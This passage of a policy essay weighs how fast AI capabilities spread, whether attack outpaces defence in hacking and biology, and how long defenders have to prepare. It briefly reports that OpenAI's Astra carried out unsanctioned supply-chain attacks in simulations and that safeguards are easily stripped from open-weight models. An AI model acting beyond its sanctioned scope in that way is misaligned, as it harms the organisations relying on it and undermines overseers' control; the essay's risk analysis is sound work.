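One reason latecomers can catch up is that performance can hit a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spends a hundred times more on reading digits gains practically nothing. Criminal uses may have ceilings too. Once a latecomer's model can explain every step of making a known pathogen, a more capable model can't explain it much better, so the latecomer has caught up for that purpose. The leader can still run more copies of its model, which helps with some kinds of defence.

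A lead is also less useful where a capability favours attack over defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues say that a very good protein model cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

If models above a certain performance turn out to be uncontrollable, a lead may not help. A careful leader can refuse to deploy such a model, but the cost of building one still falls. The leader cannot safely use the model for defence, and if it slows down to work on safety, its rivals catch up. Pilz and colleagues say that developers could agree to pause together, but that a pause is likely to work only while few of them have the capability, and the number of such developers grows the longer the pause lasts.

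### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, draws a distinction that follows from the access effect. Some policies target the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. Others target a fixed capability, such as policies to keep novices from getting a model that can help them hack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, so a policy that targets it only has to cover a few large companies, while a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so the same policy has to cover more and more people.

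Toner compares this with an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors only have to watch large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually a bomb needs so little uranium that anyone with a big enough plot of land falls under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. The regime becomes more invasive and less effective every year. AI has developed this way, though nuclear weapons have not. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster can run on a gaming chip in a laptop.

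Export controls on chips might limit how many actors can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips used for a frontier model, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Premise 1 concerns a fixed capability, because a terrorist who wants a pathogen needs a model that is good enough and doesn't care whether a better one exists. Toner accepts limited delays to the spread of such models, mainly to give defenders time to prepare. The value of a delay depends on how fast the cost of reaching that capability falls.

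### How fast training gets cheaper

The most commonly cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold each year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *N* (its weights) and the amount of text *D* used to train it:

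*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of text count for more each year, at a constant exponential rate, and estimated the rates that best matched the record. Because training compute is roughly 6*ND*, adding the two rates gives the rate for compute. They found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later refinements such as training a model to reason at length before it answers.

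A second problem with measuring long-run progress is that tests become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to put many tests on one scale, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the study's main result as sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Two alternative methods in the study gave about tenfold and about twentyfold.

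The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median across all levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

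The slopes behind those two numbers ranged from about twofold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader called this a sign that the method was unreliable. The reader also suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had driven the result. Their developers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which makes any later model look efficient by comparison. When the author removed those two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The author expected about 20-fold progress the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

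The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how efficiently somebody can repeat what a leader has already done. The follower knows that it is possible, and can often train on the leader's answers. Epoch AI describes an early case of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of how efficiently the frontier itself advances don't include these advantages, and tend to be lower. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for premise 1, but it would probably slow down if governments stopped leaders from training new models or outsiders from learning from them.

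All the estimates also suffer from poor data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and developers can tune a model to do well on known tests without making it equally good at anything else. One study assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any moment. The Epoch AI piece, written by someone who worked on that study, now calls this assumption clearly false. The piece gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but says this guess could change from day to day.

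### From $500 million to $50,000

Suppose a dangerous model costs $500 million to train today, and the capability will count as widely affordable once it costs $50,000, which a small business or a criminal gang could pay. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes ln(10,000)/ln(*g*) years if it falls *g*-fold a year. If someone publishes a method today that makes training 1,000 times cheaper, the cost immediately drops to $500,000 and only has to fall by another factor of ten.

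| Annual fall in cost | Years without a breakthrough | Years with a 1,000-fold breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times a little. If chips keep doubling in price performance every two years, a threefold annual fall becomes 4.2-fold, and 8.4 years become 6.4. But the times could also be longer, because the table assumes that each rate continues for years and that outsiders learn of new methods immediately. The 60-fold rate may well not last, since it was measured over a couple of years when developers were discovering how to train reasoning models.

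Even in the slowest case, something that only a giant company can afford comes within a small group's budget in under a decade. Premise 1 therefore doesn't need a breakthrough for a dangerous capability to reach many hands. The breakthrough cuts the wait by three-quarters, which could leave a government months to prepare instead of years.

A price of $50,000 is still too high for the 100 million people in the earlier calculation about the apocalyptic residual. If the cost fell threefold a year, it would take about 12.6 years to reach $500. But most people would never have to train the model themselves, because if a few thousand groups can afford to, only one of them has to put the weights on the internet.

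Companies already do this with models that are not far behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have lagged the most capable closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag appears to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The true gap may be wider than such scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

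Even eight months is much less than most of the times in the table. As long as companies keep publishing models this close to the frontier, someone who wants a dangerous capability can wait and download it, and a breakthrough in training would add little. A breakthrough would matter most if governments had already persuaded or forced developers to stop publishing, and had made weights hard to steal. Those governments would know which companies to approach, since training a model near the frontier still takes a big cluster. A training method that needed far less compute would undo their work by making big clusters unnecessary.

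### Reasons to doubt a sudden breakthrough

A thousandfold gain from one discovery would be extraordinary. The best candidate for a precedent is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which researchers introduced in 2017 to replace an older design called the LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates, based on training small models of both kinds, that the transformer was about 77 times more efficient at the compute levels of 2017.

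They also looked for the sources of the rest of the progress since 2012 by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, gave a factor of 21.7, while the actual total was 7.9.

The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, however. An early version's advantage, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, was 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text added another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put the total at 22,000-fold. For very small training runs,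 of around 10¹⁶ operations, total progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones. Even if that also holds for future discoveries, a breakthrough could let people with a few chips train dangerous AI. The "small" scale in this comparison is only about 10¹⁶ operations, which a single gaming card can perform in a few minutes. Proliferation depends on the gain at the scale of the training run that the new method replaces. By Gundlach and colleagues' definition, an algorithm with a gain of *f* at compute *C* needs only *C*/*f* to match what the old one did with *C*. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today, and a new design has a gain of 1,000 at that scale. Then 10²² operations are enough, even if the design barely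 improves tiny models. Ten H100 chips, each performing a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do this in about a month.

These results are uncertain. The 2023 compute budgets are tens of thousands of times larger than those used in the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or anything discovered after 2023. The results do show that progress has been uneven, with long periods of small refinements and an occasional big change of design. That makes a sudden jump somewhat more plausible than it would be if progress had been smooth, although the biggest jump on record was well short of 1,000-fold when it appeared.

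The need for large amounts of compute may be a greater obstacle to finding a breakthrough than to using one. If a method outperforms others only in large training runs, researchers with a few chips will not notice its advantage. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest took a lot of compute to develop and validate. OpenAI's Alex Paino, quoted by Epoch AI, has described the opposite problem, in which ideas that look good in small experiments disappoint in large ones.

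This makes it likely that a breakthrough would come from a large company, which a government can find and which has commercial reasons to keep the method secret. That might give the government a chance to act before the method spreads, perhaps by restricting the research itself. But anyone who learns the result can skip the failed experiments the company paid for.

Training a model with less compute also doesn't guarantee that running it will take less. Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that one copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips. Whether a breakthrough reduces this number depends on where the savings come from. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If a 1,000-fold saving came equally from both, the model would be about 32 times smaller and would need one or two chips instead of a few dozen. If it came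 entirely from needing less text, the model would be as big as before. Reasoning models can increase the compute users need, because they get better answers by computing for longer.

Someone who wants advice on growing a virus needs only one copy of a model, which can be slow, while breaking into thousands of companies at once requires many fast copies. The cost of running a model is therefore a weaker protection against a biological attack than against mass hacking, even though a single successful biological attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

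Another kind of breakthrough would spread even faster because it needs no new model. Developers can often improve a finished model with further training or better ways of using it, and Epoch AI cites estimates that a single innovation of this type usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Toner mentions that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Anyone who had downloaded the weights a year earlier could apply those techniques. A factor of 5 to 30 is far less than 1,000, but it might be enough if the downloaded model was already close to being dangerous.

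### DeepSeek as a precedent

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release and with less training compute. According to Epoch AI, if the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold every year, a competent follower should be able to catch up in months with less compute, especially if it trains partly on the leader's outputs. Many people instead saw R1 as the breakthrough that would end the advantage of large clusters.

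DeepSeek's later models can also be explained without a breakthrough. The discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the speed assumed above, that is about 300 years of work for one H100, or nearly two months for 2,000 of them. Few groups have 2,000 such chips, and those that do are fairly easy to find. With a thousandfold breakthrough, one chip could have trained the model in under four months.

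R1's test scores also overstated how useful it was. In the industry newsletter article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think two newer open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, open-weight models became practically competitive about a year and a half after R1's release, through a series of ordinary improvements. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but not that sudden discoveries cause the spread.

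### If AI does the research

People have made most of these discoveries so far, and the number of good researchers is limited. If AI systems could do the research, each improvement might make them better at it, and they would then find the next improvement sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. If one is possible, limits on hardware would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly, and safeguards designed for slower progress could fail before anyone replaced them.

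Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces. Economists and AI researchers express this as a number, which is 1 if doubling all the research done so far also doubles the efficiency of training. The loop speeds up if the number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and have errors in both directions. Some are based on training getting only three times more efficient each year, and a higher rate would raise them considerably. But they also attribute to research some gains that may have come from larger training runs, which automated researchers can't do without more chips. The writer expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold gain in a single year once AI research is automated.

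That is a hundred times as large as the breakthrough in the worked example, and 15% is not a small probability for such an event. But the estimate is one person's informal judgement, and it concerns how much efficiency improves, not who benefits. The first companies to automate their research would presumably be those with the most chips, since they could run the most AI researchers and the largest experiments. Pilz and colleagues expect this could widen the leaders' advantage. So for a while, such a breakthrough might concentrate power more than spread it.

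Kembery suggests that the effect could later reverse, as methods found at the frontier reduce the compute everyone else needs. A company can lock up its model weights, which are a very large file, and detect attempts to copy them. But the idea behind a better algorithm may fit on a few pages, and an employee who understands it can take it to their next job without copying anything.

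## When attack is easier than defence

If the idea behind a much cheaper training method leaked, thousands of groups could end up with the same dangerous model. The harm they could do would depend partly on how easily everyone else could protect themselves. A device that opens every lock in a city would be only a nuisance if a lock that resists it cost a pound, but it would be a disaster if nobody could make such a lock. According to premise 2, powerful AI would be like a device that no lock can resist.

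### Cheap to cause, expensive to stop

Offence dominance means that causing a harm costs much less than preventing or repairing it. A break-in to a hospital's computers would be an example if it cost criminals £10,000, while keeping them out would have cost the hospital £1 million and rebuilding its records afterwards would cost £2 million. It would not be an example if £5,000 of routine software updates would have kept them out, even if the hospital skipped the updates and suffered the same damage.

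An attack can be very destructive without being offence-dominant. The hijackers of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, but a reinforced cockpit door makes the same attack much harder and costs little compared with an airliner. Graffiti is offence-dominant, because it costs more to remove than to spray, but it isn't catastrophic. The argument for a coercive regime depends on a harm being both catastrophic and much easier to cause than to stop.

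States also worry about first-strike advantage, the benefit of attacking before an enemy does. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, distinguish this from the cost of attack and defence. In Bostrom's imagined Cold War with trackable submarines, a government strikes first because it might lose its own missiles if it waits. A misanthrope with a pathogen doesn't have this reason to attack early, because he has no rival to disarm.

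Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an attack with a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. One measure of the balance is then

*R*(*D*) = *D* ÷ (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*)

where *S* is some chosen level of success. If the hospital has spent £1 million and criminals can still get in for £10,000, the ratio is 100. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The ratio depends on the kind of attack, who is involved and what the attacker wants, so there is no single balance for "cyberspace", let alone for AI. It can also change as the defender spends more.

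Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance much, partly because a graph of deaths in conflict shows no obvious long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. That seems right. Countries with nuclear missiles have hardly any defence against each other, yet those missiles have never killed anyone, because governments fear retaliation. The long record may show that people usually find some way to avoid the worst, which is mildly reassuring, but fear of retaliation doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual.

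### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both double their efforts, the balance between them often changes. A wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk round the half-wall. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, where the French fortifications known as the Maginot Line did not reach. Cost was a significant reason the line stopped short. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

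They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, with each side's discoveries random and unrelated to the other's. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it. The defender misses a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N*, and the expected number of usable flaws is

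*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

as long as neither side has found everything. The table works this out for a program with 100 flaws, measuring effort by the number of flaws it finds.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | No effort is enough |

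At first the two sides find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as extra searching by both sides, so the model predicts that they will help attackers for a while and defenders in the end.

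The last column is less favourable to defenders. When the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who needs only one that the defender missed can still expect to find it with a ninth of the defender's effort. The attacker needs as much effort as the defender only when the defender has found 99. A bank that can tolerate an occasional break-in is fairly safe long before that, but the operator of a system where one break-in would be catastrophic has to find nearly every flaw.

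The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers write new code every day, much of it now with AI. Defenders win in the long run only if they find and repair flaws faster than developers create them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this and finds that the expected number of successful exploits can grow without limit if attackers arrive too quickly. The threshold depends on whichever is smaller, the rate at which defenders discover flaws or the amount by which their repair rate exceeds the rate of new flaws. More bug reports won't help, for example, if AI already produces a thousand accurate ones a week and the engineers can fix only fifty.

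Defenders may not buy a defence even when they can afford it. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender with an unlimited budget can always find and repair enough flaws to make attack pointless, but tolerating some attacks is sometimes cheaper. The choice depends on how much the defender stands to lose. A water company that would bear only a small part of the harm from a poisoned city might rationally spend too little on defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. A company that invests too little never reaches the later, defensive part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

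For some weapons, greater investment by both sides may never favour defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with each interceptor working 90 per cent of the time. On average, one missile in an attack of ten gets through. If both sides spend a hundred times more, the attack has a thousand missiles and a hundred get through. To prevent this, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and coordinate their movements, so a protective swarm round a target is more plausible, though Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain that it would work.

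### A harm that nobody can patch

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future research, but their explanation of why defenders eventually win suggests what would make pathogens hard to defend against. Defenders win when fully protecting any one point stops an attack there, and when they have the resources to fully protect every point. A software company can meet both conditions to some extent, because it can write one fix and send it to millions of machines overnight.

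The closest thing to a software patch for a pathogen is a vaccine, but someone has to invent it, test it on people, manufacture it and give it to billions, some of whom will refuse. It may protect against only one pathogen or a family of related ones, and scientists can't work through a list of all possible pathogens as engineers might work through the flaws in a program. Broader protections such as cleaner indoor air would work against many pathogens at once, but providing them everywhere would be a vast building project.

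A pathogen also copies itself, so an infection that gets past one gap may need no further help from the attacker, whereas a burglar has to break into each house separately. The attacker therefore needs only one success, as in the last column of the table, and the defender may have no way of getting close to 100 per cent. For a contagious agent with no existing treatment, repair is therefore extremely expensive. Whether the harm is offence-dominant then depends on how cheaply someone can make and release the agent, and how cheaply others can stop them first.

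### What the 2026 hacking tests measured

Most measurements so far concern attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives them self-contained hacking exercises and estimates how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a February estimate that the length of exercise the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

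These figures are rough. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the exercises and estimated the times for the rest. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they are too easy to show how good it is. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI also limited how much text a model could process per exercise, which it says understates what recent models can do.

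In its other test, which is closer to a real attack, AISI builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can complete the long chain of steps needed to take one over. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

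The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI also notes that the networks have no security staff monitoring them, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. It says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AISI measured *F*(*A*, *D*) with *D* close to zero. The results are good evidence that attacking neglected networks is getting cheaper, but they don't show how much a defender would have to spend to stop the same model, which is what premise 2 is about. AISI is building tests with active defences, which should provide more evidence on this.

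Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, has tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), compared with 34 (15 per cent) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent for risky actions. In September, *Path to Astra* designated it OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High in the company's risk framework. OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid a label that brings restrictions, although it may also want customers to know how capable its model is. The designation reflects how much damage OpenAI thinks the model could do without safeguards, so a model could deserve it even if defenders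 using the same model would have the advantage over attackers.

There is some evidence that defenders benefit. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on how to do this. AISI gives no numbers, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence about attack. Finding a flaw also takes largely the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that tools for detecting flaws can help attackers find ways in. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers will have trouble making a model that is excellent at repairing software but useless for breaking it, and attackers and defenders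 will both keep getting better tools whether or not anyone intends it.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Researchers have tested whether AI makes a biological attacker's work easier by watching people try to do similar work. The largest such experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

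Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and the group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

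OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research non-profit one of whose staff worked on the trial. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A video can show a novice what healthy cells look like, but the novice may not know how to describe their own cells to a model.

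This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn ordinary people into virologists, but poor evidence about modest effects, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

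Whether the result holds for later models depends on why people failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given bad advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Bad advice is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but nobody knows how much of the failure it caused.

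The participants also got less out of the models than they could have, as happens in written tests too. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on a difficult virology test, novices with AI 28 per cent, and recent models working alone between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices would have scored about twice as high by copying a recent model's answers. People may get better at using AI, or they may leave more of the work to it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, and that experts can use them to try many more designs than before. Hong and colleagues tested neither such agents nor trained biologists, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

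Some limitations of the trial may make AI look more dangerous than it is. Unlike an actual attacker, the participants started with a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody was trying to catch them. They also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project.

Most newer studies did not take place in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes one in which novices solved biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published a small trial in which novices used one of two models to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither its own model, Beam, nor the existing open-weight model Kimi K3 gave them material help. The trial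 can't rule out much, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others', and nobody tested whether the plans would work. It also compared Beam with another recent model, so it can indicate whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but not how much danger already exists. Reflection says that it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but the only large laboratory trial published so far tested models that are now more than a year old.

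Even a large effect in a laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold effect in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. That is only informed opinion, and the forecasters may have been thinking about the other things an attacker needs. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from capable open-weight models, but she describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. An attacker still has to get the materials, make and test the agent, and release it.

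Each step gives defenders a chance to intervene, sometimes at low cost. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders, which costs very little compared with a pandemic. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a November 2026 report in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Defence becomes much harder once a pathogen is released, because the defender may then have to protect the whole world.

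### When stronger AI can protect people from weaker AI

The best-funded developers usually have the best models, and most of them would presumably help defend against an attack. Their help would be enough only if a stronger model can counter what a weaker one does.

In software, a defender with a stronger model can often protect against attackers with weaker ones. Suppose that, in the program with 100 flaws, the defender's strong model finds 80 and an attacker's weak model finds 30. If the discoveries are unrelated, the defender will have missed about a fifth of the attacker's 30, which leaves six usable flaws. But the weak model will probably find mostly easy flaws, and the strong model will probably find those too. If the strong model finds all 30, the attacker has no usable flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise conclude that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender.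 Overlap also limits the advantage of having many attackers, because a thousand criminals who download the same model may keep finding the same flaws, and the defender can block them all by repairing those flaws.

This works only if defenders fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was about as good at hacking exercises as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will catch up with more recent advances as quickly. If they do, defenders who get a new model on the day of its release have roughly five months to find the flaws it can find, write the repairs and persuade everyone to install them. A company that updates its software automatically could manage that. Programmes that give defenders early access lengthen the head start, but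 a factory whose machines run on software that the supplier stopped maintaining ten years ago would still go without repairs, however good the supplier's AI is now.

Using the strongest model for defence also carries risks. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A hospital that gives such a model access to its network has to either trust it or pay for people and systems to supervise it, which adds to the cost of defence.

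A better model helps less against a pathogen that has already escaped. Suppose infections double every five days and nobody changes their behaviour. After 100 days, or 20 doublings, one infection has become about a million. If AI designs a vaccine in a day instead of a month, it saves almost six doublings, which makes the outbreak more than 50 times smaller when the vaccine arrives. But if testing, manufacturing and distribution take 100 days, even an AI that designs the vaccine instantly can't prevent the first million infections.

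Stronger AI might do more at an early stage, by spotting suspicious DNA orders before a release or detecting an unusual infection while only a few people have it. Governments have started to pay for this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The funding is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic, and it is too early to know what the lab will achieve.

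### Where premise 2 holds

For neglected computer systems, premise 2 is at least half true already. Attackers can use AI cheaply, and the owners of old or badly run networks would have to spend a lot to catch up. The other half, that the damage would be catastrophic, is doubtful. Companies can usually restore data from backups and replace machines, and most intrusions fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A simultaneous attack on many power grids might reach it if the power stayed off long enough for food and water to run out. That would take far more than the tests have shown, because the attackers would have to succeed against many defended grids and keep operators from restoring power.

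Well-maintained software is more likely to follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, with a bad period for defenders before a better one. Nobody knows how long the bad period would last. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could make it worse by giving many attackers better tools before defenders had installed fixes, but it would also let defenders run their searches with fewer resources.

Biology gives premise 2 its best support, provided attackers don't need specialised materials. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that suggests offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If a model enabled a novice to make a contagious, lethal and untreatable agent from easily available materials, causing the harm would cost almost nothing compared with repairing it, and stronger AI elsewhere could reduce the death toll without preventing the disaster. No published trial shows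 that a model can give a novice this ability. If the attacker still needed specialised materials, a model's advice would not be enough, and governments can control such materials without monitoring everybody's computers.

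## Adapting to widespread AI before attackers can use it

A government can check DNA orders, or pay a water company to replace old control equipment, without knowing who is running which AI model. But premise 4 is that attackers would be ready before defenders had finished this work. Whether that is true depends on how much warning defenders get and how long their work takes.

### What opens and closes an adaptation buffer

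Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare. It begins when it is clear that AI will soon be able to do a particular dangerous task, and ends when models that can do it are widely available. During this time, defenders such as hospitals know what to prepare for, but few attackers have the capability yet. The buffer can last longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models, which has recently averaged about four months, because researchers may see a capability coming before any company has built a model with it.

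Better forecasting can lengthen a buffer by starting it earlier. Researchers can improve their forecasts by, for instance, running trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous laboratory work. Developers can also delay the end of the buffer by keeping a new model private for a while, which is the kind of limited delay that Toner accepts.

In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The one large laboratory trial of models from that year later found little evidence that they gave novices the skills of virologists. If her warning was early, that was a much better mistake than a late warning, because it gave health agencies more time. But an agency that has prepared twice for something that didn't happen may not prepare a third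 time.

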